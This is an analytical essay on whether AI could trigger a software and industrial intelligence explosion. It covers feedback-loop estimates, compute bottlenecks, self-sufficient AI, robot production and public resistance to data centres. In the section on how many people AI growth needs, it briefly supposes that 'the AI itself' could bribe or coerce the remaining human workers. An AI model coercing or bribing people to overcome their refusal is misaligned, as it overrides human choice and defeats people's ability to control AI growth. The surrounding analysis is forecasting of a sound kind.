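A company that could not get more chips could still use its AGI to improve its software. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) gives the early example of AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind agent that found algorithms that cut the time needed to train a large language model by 1%. The freed chips can train a slightly better model or run slightly more copies of the AI, and those copies can look for more ways to save computing.

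If this loop made progress faster and faster on a fixed stock of chips, the result would be a software intelligence explosion, and a shortage of chips would do little to slow AI in the first years after AGI. If the loop were too weak for this, the shortage would slow progress.

### When the loop speeds up

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson explain the difference with a toy model in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Suppose a company's chips can run one AGI, which writes one research paper a month, and two papers contain enough ideas to halve the computing an AGI needs. After two months the same chips can run two AGIs. The easy ideas are now gone, so the next halving takes six papers, which two AGIs write in three months. The one after that takes 18 papers, which four AGIs write in four and a half months. The number of AGIs doubles each time,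 but the number of papers needed triples, so progress slows.

Suppose each halving takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last. The waits between halvings shrink to 1.5 months, then to just over one month, and in theory efficiency becomes infinite after eight months. In practice, something else would limit efficiency before then.

Eth and Davidson reduce this to one number, r, which is how many times software efficiency doubles when the total amount of research ever done doubles. Progress accelerates if r is above 1. Each doubling of efficiency takes 2<sup>1/r − 1</sup> times as long as the one before. If r is 3 and the first doubling takes a month, the next takes about 19 days and the one after that about 12.

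If r is 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last. If the first takes one month, efficiency would still rise about 30-fold in ten months. After ten years it would have doubled about 12 times, a 4,000-fold gain, though the twelfth doubling would take more than two years. So when the feedback loop is too weak for an explosion, the software keeps improving, but more and more slowly.

### Why ideas get harder to find

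The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues concluded in 2020 that ideas were getting harder to find. Keeping up the regular doubling of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. They estimated that research productivity across the American economy halves about every 13 years. Researchers tend to make the easy discoveries first, and newcomers then have more to learn before they can contribute.

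Some economists dispute this. According to *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026), they argue that ideas are getting cheaper to produce, that the measurements are flawed, or that new technologies have become less disruptive while research is as efficient as ever.

David Thorstad bases one of his main arguments against an intelligence explosion on this pattern. If good ideas get harder to find, each proportionate gain in ability takes more research than the last, so he expects growth to slow instead of compounding as Chalmers's argument requires. He also points out that exponential growth in computing has often brought only steady gains in performance, for example in chess ratings.

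The point about chess depends on how skill is measured, since a steady rise in Elo rating is an exponential rise in a player's odds of beating a given opponent.

Bloom's finding is a better argument, but his own example of chips shows that it doesn't settle the matter. An 18-fold increase in researchers is just over four doublings. Over the same decades, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 20 times. That makes r about 5, far above the threshold, even though ideas in the field had become much harder to find. Forethought puts r for computer hardware at 5 to 7, but warns that this may be too high. Thorstad is right that research gets harder, but an explosion only requires that it doesn't get harder too quickly.

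Genewein and colleagues expect automated research to outweigh the growing difficulty, perhaps by a wide margin, provided AI becomes a useful researcher before progress stops. A sudden increase in the number of researchers would certainly speed up progress for a while, but whether that led to further speed-ups would still depend on r.

### Estimates of the return to research

Dividing the two growth rates that Trammell described, of algorithms and of research effort, gives an estimate of r. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, and Forethought collect estimates, most of them from Epoch AI:

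| Software | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (used for planning and scheduling) | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.2 to 1.4 |
| Learning from less data by trial and error | 1.6 |
| Training language models | 1.9 |
| Solving logic puzzles | 3.5 |

The uncertainty within each row is large. One estimate for image recognition is 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. Eth and Davidson raise the figures to allow for improvements made after training and for entirely new abilities, to get a best guess of 1 to 4. They then lower it to between 0.5 and 2, because researchers made the past gains while their supply of computing was growing. Both adjustments are judgments, and the final range allows for either an explosion or a fizzle.

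Karthik Tadepalli, of the research organisation GovAI, objects to treating the number and quality of researchers as interchangeable. If they were, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. He therefore separates efficiency, how much research a given amount of computing produces on tasks AI can do, from capability, the share of research tasks AI can do at all.

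An intelligence explosion needs both the efficiency and the capability of AI researchers to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the company can run more and more AI researchers, but the tasks they can't do slow down the rest. If only capability improves, a fixed number of AI researchers has to cover more tasks.

Tadepalli estimates that the computing needed for a fixed task falls about 2.5-fold a year, while research staff at the leading labs grows about 2.4-fold. The ratio of the two growth rates gives a return of 1.07 for efficiency, just above the threshold of 1. For capability, he estimates a return of 3.45 from METR's time horizons and the lengths of its tasks. On his assumptions, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the research work that people still do.

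He then drew 200,000 combinations of plausible inputs, and both returns came out above 1 in 49% of them. He warns that this isn't the probability of an explosion, because the data are too noisy and describe the past. The more useful result is that efficiency was the weaker return in 80% of the draws. Knowing how fast efficiency really improves would remove 45% of the uncertainty, and published estimates of that rate differ by a factor of ten. His model also counts only the computing that runs AI researchers, not the computing they need for experiments.

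### The ceiling on speed

AI research depends on experiments, because it is hard to predict which changes to a model will help. Once the AI researchers had made the best possible use of the available chips, more researchers might add little. Economists describe such limits with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution:

Y = [αK<sup>ρ</sup> + (1 − α)L<sup>ρ</sup>]<sup>1/ρ</sup>

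- Y is the pace of software progress, with today's pace set to 1.
- K is the computing available for experiments, also 1 today.
- L is research labour, human and artificial, again 1 today.
- α, between 0 and 1, is the weight on computing.
- ρ measures how easily labour and computing replace each other. At 1 they are interchangeable. Below 0 they are complements, so a shortage of one limits what the other can achieve.

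The elasticity of substitution itself, σ, is 1/(1 − ρ). It is below 1 for complements and above 1 for substitutes.

If K stays at 1 and ρ is negative, L<sup>ρ</sup> shrinks towards zero as L grows without limit, and Y can't exceed α<sup>1/ρ</sup>. With equal weights, the ceiling is 0.5<sup>1/ρ</sup>.

| ρ | σ | Pace with 1,000 times the labour | With a million times | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
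| −0.4 | 0.71 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 18 | 109 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1 | 32 | 1,000 | No ceiling |

Small differences in ρ have little effect at first but a very large one later. The ceiling also depends on the weights, so if computing had a weight of 0.7, the ceiling at ρ = −0.4 would be only 2.4.

Critics at Epoch AI pointed to an estimate of σ for American manufacturing of 0.7, which makes ρ about −0.4 and the ceiling about 6. Once research hit that ceiling, progress would slow. Suppose software efficiency doubles every six months now, as Eth and Davidson estimate, and r is 1. At six times the present pace, the first doubling takes one month. But research effort has stopped growing, while each doubling takes twice as much work as the last, so the next doublings take two months, four, eight and so on. Seven doublings, a 128-fold gain, take more than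 ten years, and the last takes over five of them. If software kept doubling every six months, it would improve about a million-fold in a decade. By the end, progress would look much like a plateau unless the supply of chips grew.

### What the labs' spending shows

Nobody has measured ρ directly for AI research. Whitfill and Wu, economists at MIT and Yale, tried to infer σ from what AI companies buy. If computing gets cheaper compared with researchers' wages, a company that can easily replace one with the other will buy much more computing per researcher. Whitfill and Wu collected 27 company-years of data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, covering 2014 to 2024.

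Their baseline estimate of σ is 2.58, which makes labour and computing strong substitutes, so there would be no ceiling. When they assumed instead that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest models, and counted those experiments rather than raw computing, their estimate of σ fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

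The two estimates disagree because they use different prices. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages, yet companies spent a growing share of their budgets on it, as buyers do when one thing can replace another. But the largest models grew so quickly that the price of a single near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. Companies that spend a growing share of their budgets on something that is becoming more expensive presumably can't replace it.

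Whitfill and Wu say it isn't obvious which version is right. The baseline has better data, but accounting for the size of training runs completely changed the answer, which should not have happened if the baseline were correct.

The second estimate has a serious weakness of its own. The two economists had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. This fixes the number of frontier experiments each company could run, but the method depends on seeing how companies adjust that number, so it can't reveal much. The ratio is also doubtful, because Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used only about 10% of its research and development computing that year for final training runs and the rest for experiments. A reader might not change their view much in either direction on this evidence, and the economists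 are nearly as cautious.

### Davidson's reply

Davidson answers this objection in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He doubts that figures from manufacturing apply to AI research. They come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied by only about a factor of two, whereas an intelligence explosion would change it by many factors of ten. They also measure the effect of more workers, not of smarter or faster ones. In a survey he cites, the median guess of eight AI researchers was that progress would be six times faster if every researcher were as good as the best.

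Long-run estimates also tend to put ρ closer to zero, perhaps because firms eventually reorganise around whatever they have plenty of. Factories take years to do this, but Davidson thinks fast-thinking AGIs could do it in days or weeks.

His most important argument is that researchers need experiments rather than computing as such. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. So the number of experiments, one of the inputs that the objection treats as fixed, would grow.

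A critic could object that only experiments near the size of the largest models are useful, and that better algorithms don't allow more of them if the largest models grow too. Davidson replies that progress in algorithms has not slowed over the past ten years, even though the number of such experiments the world could run fell sharply because training runs grew faster than the supply of chips. Small experiments can also be informative. For example, OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing.

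Small experiments may be less useful for finding algorithms than for predicting results, though. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found in 2025 that algorithms for the basic training stage had improved about 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) works through an extreme case in which better algorithms help only if training computing grows too, so ability would stop improving with a fixed stock of chips. The paper also offers a less gloomy explanation for the gap between the two rates, which is that developers expected to have more computing each year and looked for algorithms that would suit it. A company stuck with the same chips would look for different algorithms.

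Davidson also thinks the ceilings that economists' estimates imply are implausibly low. He argues that a company with unlimited brilliant researchers could design better experiments, stop failing ones early and improve every part of the software, so he would expect a maximum speed-up of at least tenfold. This is the weakest part of his case, because it relies on an intuition that anyone who takes the objection seriously would dispute, and he concedes that a sceptic could do so.

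He concludes that ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0, so a shortage of computing would hold back an explosion only in its later stages. He gives a 10 to 40% chance that effective training compute could rise 100,000-fold within a year without more hardware. That threshold is so high that a thousandfold rise in the same year would not meet it.

### Is the feedback strong enough yet?

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the current strength of the loop. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. On past trends, gaining one point takes about 15% more algorithmic efficiency. They also assume that research effort and efficiency have been growing at the same rate, about threefold a year. Each extra point would therefore have to make AI research about 15% more productive to sustain progress without more people or chips. If the gain were larger,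 progress would accelerate.

They then compare this threshold with how much AI seems to have sped up research so far. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when the evidence that AI sped up engineers at all was inconclusive. Anthropic's engineers have since reported that AI makes them about four times as productive, which is a gain of about 9% a point, compounded. To reach the threshold, research would have had to speed up about tenfold over the same 16 points.

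The fourfold figure is one of several that the labs have published about themselves:

- Anthropic says its engineers merged about eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.
- Anthropic also compared decisions about AI research made by its staff and by Claude. Its Mythos Preview model did better 64% of the time, up from 50% for models released in 2025.
- In September 2026, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development under human supervision, up from under 1% in February.
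- OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing spent on running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months.

All of these are self-reported, by companies that benefit from seeming to be ahead. OpenAI's figure measures how much computing its models used, so it could rise without any more progress. Anthropic used its own models to produce the 26% rating, which covers 378 kinds of task weighted by staff time. Tadepalli notes that the company has published neither the list nor the individual ratings. Even if the 26% is accurate, research would go only 1.35 times as fast if Claude did that share instantly and the rest took as long as before. Claude presumably helps with the rest too, but the figure doesn't show by how much.

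People are also poor judges of their own speed. In a 2025 trial by METR, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. The tools have improved greatly since then, and technical workers surveyed by METR in 2026 reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, well short of Anthropic's fourfold. Counting output can also mislead. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* reports that scientists who use AI publish about three times as many papers, while the range of topics that scientists study has shrunk by nearly 5%.

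Cunningham and colleagues' estimate fell short of the threshold even though it used a figure they think is too high, so their conclusion that progress was not yet feeding on itself looks fairly safe. It is weaker evidence about the future. They expect the gain per point to keep rising, since going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2, and they don't rule out crossing the threshold soon.

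### Spurts that run out

Even a loop that crosses the threshold may not stay above it. AI will probably be better at improving some parts of a model's software than others. Suppose a training run has two steps that cost the same, and AI makes one of them 100 times cheaper. The whole run then costs about half as much, and making that step even cheaper would save almost nothing. Some parts also have limited room for improvement. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues call a temporary period above the threshold a growth spurt.

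Burtsev, whose model treats physical shortages separately from the loop, expresses the balance as a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for a disease:

R = χa/σ

Here a is how much a gain in AI ability could raise the productivity of later research, and χ is the fraction of this that survives testing, training and release. σ is the rate at which further progress gets harder, and is unrelated to substitution here. With made-up numbers, if a gain could raise productivity by 30%, half of that survives and the next gain is 10% harder, R is 1.5. When R is above 1, the effects of each improvement grow from one generation of models to the next, and when it is below 1, they fade.

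In this model, adding researchers or chips speeds up progress without changing R, so fast progress doesn't prove that AI is driving it. R can also rise above 1 before anyone notices, and it can exceed 1 for a group of labs that learn from each other even if it wouldn't for any of them alone.

The time needed to build each new model limits how fast progress can go. If R is 1.5 and a generation takes six months, the effects grow at most 1.5-fold every six months, however many researchers there are. Companies could use gains in training efficiency to shorten the cycle, but that would leave less of the gain for making models more capable. Eth and Davidson suggest that after a 30-fold gain, a developer could cut its training runs to a third of their length and still use ten times as much effective compute in each.

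As the best ideas within an approach to AI run out, σ rises and R falls back below 1, until a new approach opens up more room for progress. Burtsev's simulations, which use illustrative numbers, show how much the timing matters. The step from AGI to ASI takes 72 years with no feedback and less than six months with very strong feedback. In a scenario between these, R rises above 1 only briefly and drops below it again before AGI arrives. AGI comes 11 years earlier than without feedback, but ASI still takes almost 12 more years.

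## What would AI growth still need from people?

Someone would have to keep the power stations running however fast AI improved its own software. Robots lag well behind language models, so the first AGI will probably do only mental work. People would still have to mine the copper, build and wire the data centres, and run the chip factories. They would also own the land and the chips, put up the money, buy what the AGI produced and sign the permits, and any of them could refuse to cooperate.

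### Who could stop growth alone

Existing copies of the AGI would soon stop running if the operators of power stations and data centres stopped work. They would keep running if only the builders stopped, and their software could keep improving on the chips already in place.

| Group | Could it stop growth alone? | How the AGI's owner might get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Fab workers | Yes, for years | Automate the fabs, or train new staff elsewhere |
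| Power and data-centre operators | Only if they refused nearly everywhere | Move the work to other sites |
| Officials who issue permits | Within their own country | Build in another country |
| Chip owners | Only by acting together | Rent from a rival |
| Investors | Probably not, but they could slow it a lot | Pay for chips out of earnings |
| Customers | Only if nearly all refused | Sell abroad, or use the AGI in the owner's own businesses |
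| Miners | Only by acting together in many countries | Buy from other mines |
| Builders and electricians | In one region | Build elsewhere, or pay more |
| Landowners | No | Choose another site |

Fab workers have the strongest position because they are few and hardly anyone else can do their jobs. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* (Cotra and Lee, 2026), a debate in the magazine Asterisk, the journalist Timothy B. Lee imagines that everyone in the chip industry disappears but the machines and textbooks remain. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the fabs, because thousands of people in Taiwan know things about particular machines that are hard to write down.

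A strike by workers would be less disruptive than their disappearance, since the AGI's owner could offer them far more money to return. The strike would probably last only if something stronger than wages, such as a law, kept them from going back. Taiwan's government could stop most of the world's advanced chip production by itself, but if a county refused a data centre, it would just be built elsewhere.

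Investors would have to withdraw almost completely, because even a much smaller budget for chips would keep adding to installed computing.

### Self-sufficient AI

This dependence would end with self-sufficient AI. Ajeya Cotra of METR defines it in *Self-sufficient AI* (2026) as a population of AI systems, together with the chips, factories, power supply and robots behind them, that could keep copying itself indefinitely if every person suddenly died.

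Just to keep running, the AIs would need robots to repair the power grid and replace worn-out machines. They could grow at first by making their software more efficient, so that more copies fit on the same chips. Once those efficiency gains ran out, they would have to mine high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, print chips on the wafers, and build new buildings and power plants. Eventually they would also need new materials and energy sources, and ways to deal with their pollution.

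Whether AI is self-sufficient depends on how much of it companies have deployed as well as on what it can do. Suppose AI could build and repair power stations, but people still did that work. If everyone died, the AIs might not make enough robots before the grid failed. Cotra doesn't see this as a flaw in the definition, because she expects AI companies and chip makers to race to automate their work as soon as they can. She doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay adoption inside the AI industry by more than a couple of years. The industry is not heavily regulated, its culture favors new technology, and AI companies could take over the work of slow suppliers.

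That is more convincing for chip design than for electricity or mining. Grid connections already take several years in many places, and an AI company that bought a mine would still need the mine's permits.

In January 2026 Cotra thought a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and was more likely than not within ten.

### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

Another post on Cotra's newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, divides the route to full automation into three thresholds. Applying them means imagining some part of the economy with all the people removed. In farming, output would fall to zero because the tractors would sit idle.

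- Adequacy is the point at which machines without people first produce anything at all, however slowly.
- Parity is the point at which removing the AIs would slow the work more than removing the people.
- Supremacy is the point at which removing the people would increase output. Chess is already there, since someone who helps a strong chess program can only agree with it or make it worse.

Suppose people and AIs together produce 100 units. If the AIs alone can produce 1 unit, they have reached adequacy. If they can produce 40 and the people alone can produce 30, they have reached parity. If the AIs alone can produce 101, they have reached supremacy.

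Cotra applies the thresholds to AI research and to AI production, which covers chips, fabs, fab equipment makers, power plants and everything else needed to build and run AI. She expects AI to reach adequacy in research within a couple of years and wouldn't be shocked if it already had. It would be hard to tell, because no company would hand its research over to AIs that could barely do it. Parity in research might take another couple of years, and supremacy one more year after that. She thinks AI could by then learn new skills, including controlling robots, from a tiny fraction of the data today's systems need. Automating production would then mainly require installing AI in enough places and building enough robots.

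AI that is barely self-sufficient has roughly reached adequacy in production. A general strike at that point would still cut output to a small fraction of its normal level, whereas at supremacy the AGI's owner would welcome a strike.

Others who expect fast progress also see a gap between research and production. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) puts the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 at a little under 30%, about double its author's earlier estimate. An online summary of that post, *AIs Tackle Months of Verifiable SWE, Boosting Timelines*, gives median dates of early 2031 for parity in AI research and late 2034 for parity in the AI industry and armed conflict together, and puts Cotra's date for parity in research at early 2030. The summary's dates are secondhand and deserve some caution.

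### The Asterisk debate

Lee gives self-sufficient AI less than a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years and a 10 to 20% chance of never arriving. His median estimate is 50 years. In the same debate, Cotra repeats that it will more likely than not arrive within ten years.

Cotra and Lee disagree mainly about robots. Cotra suspects that humanoid robots are not very useful yet because the AI controlling them is poor. If so, better AI would make existing designs useful, and factories already produce thousands of them. Lee thinks the robots' bodies are inadequate too. A human hand has many touch sensors and can pick something up without crushing it, which is harder for robots than dancing. A human body also lasts for decades and heals, while a prototype robot might need repairs after a few days.

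Lee bases his caution on machines he has reported on. Six years before the debate, he visited Starship, a company whose small wheeled robots delivered lunches on a university campus. The robots worked well and needed no major breakthrough, yet they still aren't everywhere. Waymo's self-driving software handled 99% of cases correctly a decade ago, but it was very hard to predict how long the remaining errors would take to fix. Lee therefore expects that it will take 10 to 20 years to go from one humanoid robot that can do what people do to the 100 million to a billion cheap, repairable ones that would replace people.

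Lee admits that delivering lunches was not very profitable. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, suggested that automating a chip factory might be, and Cotra agreed that demand for chips would push companies to build more fabs and automate them. Lee replied that fabs have probably automated most routine tasks already. The remaining staff are there partly to fix machines that go wrong, often at night, and that work depends on experience. Cotra thinks companies would train AI on this experience because it is valuable, or that AI would become good enough at learning to work things out from textbooks and trial and error. Her second answer would fail if AI had plateaued, because it assumes that general ability keeps improving.

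The two also disagree about how many people AI would need near the end. Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people keep today's AI going. She can imagine the number falling to thousands, who would wear cameras and earpieces and do odd jobs on AI's instructions alongside millions of robots. Lee thinks AI would need far more, because the remaining jobs would be scattered across many places. Even if a robot could do 99% of the work at a Chilean mine, someone would still have to be there to do the other 1%.

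The number of people AI growth needs strongly affects whether they could stop it by refusing to work. Tens of millions of people in dozens of countries could do so, though they would struggle to organise. If AI needed only a thousand, its owner (or the AI itself) could bribe or coerce them.

Cotra would like someone to count how many people AI production needs and track the number over time. She would also watch the quality of robot hands, the number of humanoids made each year, and the share of chip making and power generation done by robots. If general-purpose robotics stagnated over the next couple of years, she would push back her dates for the robot route. Lee would watch humanoids, especially their cost and how easily they can be repaired. He would take a rapid rise in their number as a sign that he was wrong, even if the robots were mediocre. If robotics advanced quickly but factories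 made few humanoids, he would conclude that specialised machines were doing most of each job and people were still doing the rest.

### The industrial explosion

Self-sufficient AI could in principle grow much faster than any human economy. Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, describe a loop in which robot factories build more and better robot factories. They expect it to start later than an intelligence explosion and run more slowly, because physical work is more varied, data about it is expensive to collect, and building factories takes longer than training AI models. They call their paper a rough research note and say they are less confident than usual in its conclusions.

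In the first phase of AI growth, AI would direct human workers. Construction workers, for example, might wear phones so that AI could watch and advise them as they work. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that output could rise about tenfold. Workers would become about twice as productive and firms about three times as productive, and twice as many people would do manual work because AI had taken the office jobs. Multiplying these gains gives a twelvefold increase, which they round down. They may be counting some gains twice, since the best firms are productive partly because they employ the best workers. Workers would also have to put up with AI watching them all day, and Davidson and Hadshar accept that regulation and people's ability to adapt would affect how fast output grows.

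Hiring people takes no physical ability, so an AGI could start on this phase immediately. In 2026, AI managers were doing something similar on a very small scale. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) mentions a real café and shop where AI managers handle staff, suppliers and government paperwork on their own. These are experiments to test how well AI copes with messy work, and are not comparable to running a construction company. At the start of the year, Cotra gave managing a profitable vending machine as an example of something Claude Opus 4.5, a leading model, could not yet do.

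In the next phase, robots replace the human workers and build more robots. The world's robot population most recently took six years to double. Davidson and Hadshar tentatively estimate that self-replicating robots would at first double in about a year, even with today's physical technology. They reason partly that a factory worth $1 billion that makes $1 billion of new machinery a year could double itself in a year. American manufacturing produces value worth about half of its physical capital each year, which suggests a doubling time of two years, and good AI management could shorten that.

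Growth would then accelerate as robots became cheaper to make. In most other industries, costs halve after production has doubled between one and ten times, and Davidson and Hadshar think one to five is likely for robots. If the first doubling takes a year and costs halve after every three doublings, the first three doublings take three years, the next three take 18 months, and the three after that take nine months. If this continued indefinitely, all the doublings together would take six years. The total would be ten years if costs halved after every five doublings, and two years if they halved after every one. Real factories couldn't keep doubling forever, but these totals show how soon they would approach physical limits.

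In the last phase, very small machines build things almost atom by atom, and the doubling time could fall to days or weeks. The evidence is that fruit flies, whose brains let them do fairly complicated things, can double their numbers in days. This shows that fast replication is possible, but not that an industrial economy could do it, since fruit flies don't build power stations. Cotra thinks superintelligent AI might go straight to such machines, which would make the supply of humanoid robots matter much less.

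Davidson and Hadshar assume that shortages of raw materials won't stop growth, because such shortages have never capped economic growth. They also assume that people let the process continue, though they say people may choose to stop at any phase.

### Robots in 2026

The industrial loop can't start until robots can do most physical work, and they are not close yet. Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for Epoch AI, that factories made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025 and that production was doubling every six months. But most of these robots can't do much useful work, and people bought them largely for research or marketing. Factories also made about 81,000 four-legged robots, 570,000 robotic arms, 16 million drones and 33 million wheeled robots, most of them vacuum cleaners. Robotic arms do the most to replace factory workers, and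 their production doubles about every eight years.

Denain and Rivière also ask what would happen if robots suddenly became capable of most manual work and demand surged at the end of 2027. New factories would take six to nine months to build in China and two years or more in most Western countries, although Western companies could convert car plants in six to ten months. The scarcest parts would be reducers, the precise gears that let a small motor move a heavy limb. Each humanoid needs 20 to 40, and current output is enough for only about 500,000 humanoids a year. Robots with very dexterous hands would need several times as many reducers. Denain and Rivière think the world could clearly make 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million, but that making more than 15 million would take unusual luck.

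If 30 million people now keep AI running, which fits Cotra's guess, factories making 5 to 10 million robots a year could replace them one for one in three to six years. Robots that worked all three shifts could do it in a third of that time. But the AI industry would probably have grown by then and need more workers. The expansion could also go faster than Denain and Rivière assume, because they have ordinary human managers running it and leave out robots that build other robots.

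### How long refusal could bind

The time between AGI and self-sufficient AI is when AI growth would depend on people's cooperation. Estimates of its length differ enormously.

| Account | Mental work | Physical work | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, interviewed by 80,000 Hours in October 2025 | AI beats the best experts at any remote job in the early 2030s | AI can make more of itself perhaps a year or two later | 1 to 2 years |
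| Redwood Research, secondhand | Parity in AI research in early 2031 | Parity in the AI industry and armed conflict in late 2034 | 3 to 4 years |
| Davidson and Hadshar | No date | Years from the first perfect humanoid to millions of them | Several years at least |
| Lee, in Cotra and Lee | Perhaps within 10 years | Median of 50 years | About 40 years |

Cotra's gap is so short partly because it starts with an AI that beats the best expert at every remote job. Such an AI is far more capable than an AGI that matches the median person, so if AGI in DeepMind's sense came several years earlier, the period after AGI when AI still depends on people would be longer. The gaps in the table are differences between median dates, not forecasts of the gaps themselves.

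If Lee is right, people could hold back AI growth throughout the first ten years after AGI. If Cotra is right, they would have to act within a few years, while fabs and power stations still needed many people. In either case, people in one country could do little if another country carried on. In the Forethought podcast conversation *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill discuss why authoritarian governments might have a structural advantage in building a robot economy, and whether such a government could lose the race to AGI and still achieve industrial dominance.

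## Would people go along with AI growth, and would refusal last?

In autumn 2026, most Americans said in polls that AI was developing too fast. Hundreds of towns and counties were trying to keep data centres out, and OpenAI had twice stopped training its best models. Yet about a billion people were using OpenAI's products, and the largest cloud companies were still rapidly increasing their spending. People can object to AI and still supply what it needs, so polls alone are weak evidence of whether refusal could cause a plateau.

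### Opinion polls

AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago, asked 2,140 American adults about AI in late September. 64% said AI was developing too quickly in the country, 8% said too slowly, and about a quarter thought the pace was right (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Majorities of Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%) said "too quickly". About eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly under half said the same of competing with China (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

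An October poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos had similar results. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports that 57% of Americans said AI was bad for society, 65% saw a high risk of it eliminating many jobs, and a third saw a high risk of human extinction. But 50% said AI was good for them personally, and 49% said it was bad.

People can tell pollsters that AI is moving too fast without accepting any particular downside of slowing it. In April 2023, soon after an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, a YouGov poll found that about 69% of Americans supported a pause, but no leading company paused.

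General unease had also stopped growing before 2026. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about the increased use of AI in daily life rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2023 and was 50% in 2025. Opinion differs widely between countries. In a 2024 Ipsos survey of 32 countries, 83% of respondents in China agreed that AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% in the United States. The Chinese respondents were more urban and better educated than the country as a whole, but that is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

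### Local bans on data centres

Voters have more power over data centres than over models, because a data centre needs land, a grid connection and permits from officials whom local people elect or can complain to. By August 2026 most American states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause new construction, according to Aton's *Coming to a county near you* (2026). In November the town of Mooresville, North Carolina, paused applications for new data centres for 12 months, and WFAE's *Mooresville approves 12-month moratorium on new data center projects* (2026) counted 56 other municipalities in the state with moratoria.

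These pauses have delayed very little. Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* reports an analysis that the research firm SemiAnalysis published in October after checking the affected projects one by one. More than 300 local moratoria covered areas with about 21 gigawatts of planned data centres, but only three projects, totalling about 2.3 gigawatts, were likely to be late. The firm expected 38 gigawatts to come online in 2027. Most moratoria didn't cover the project's site, applied to a permit the developer already had or didn't need, or would expire before they affected the project.

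Aurora, Colorado, has refused new data centres only in part and for a limited time. The city council voted on 23 November to stop reviewing data centre applications until September 2027, after rejecting a six-month moratorium in August and an indefinite one in October. OUT FRONT Magazine's *Aurora Hits Pause on New Data Centers After Intense Resident Pushback* (2026) reports that one developer abandoned a 500-megawatt project the same evening. But the moratorium doesn't cover the undeveloped land in the east of the city, and Microsoft had filed an application for another data centre hours before the vote.

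American law also makes it hard for a town to refuse data centers permanently. Courts would almost certainly strike down a permanent ban because it would exclude a legal use of land, according to The Legal 500's *Data Centers And Local Moratoria* (2026). Lawyers therefore steer councils towards temporary moratoria, although some councils want more. Moreno Valley, California, adopted a 45-day moratorium in November while it considers a permanent ban (KVCR News, *Moreno Valley, Riverside take steps to restrict data center development*, 2026).

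Opponents of data centres have won even in Loudoun County, Virginia, which has more than 200 of them. Freedom Bunker's *Data Center Alley Goes Dark* (2026) reports that Amazon paid $427 million for a former university campus there, planned four data centres, and agreed in October never to build them. The county could afford to turn Amazon down because data centres already paid for roughly 39% of its budget.

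### The Texas approval pause

Texas went further than any town. In August 2026 its governor, Greg Abbott, asked the state's grid operator, ERCOT, to audit every data centre seeking a connection, and paused approvals in the meantime. Tom's Hardware's *Texas lifts freeze on 1,800+ data center projects in Greg Abbott U-turn* reports that this affected more than 1,800 projects, which had requested 474 gigawatts, over five times the state's record electricity demand. Most of these requests will come to nothing. Kern's *Texas' First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze* (2026) quotes the head of the state's utility regulator as saying in June that "a lot of that load will not actually come here".

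On 21 September Abbott also told the state's environmental agency to issue no permits for data centres. But the agency's automated system kept clearing construction permits, so in October the agency suspended them and shut the system down. On 3 November Abbott lost his bid for re-election to Gina Hinojosa, who had predicted that he would lift the pause as soon as the vote was over. Abbott's office told the agency on 13 November that the grid operator had gathered the information it needed, and by 16 November the agency was issuing permits again (Mesa 2026, *Greg Abbott lifts Texas data center pause after Gina Hinojosa win*).

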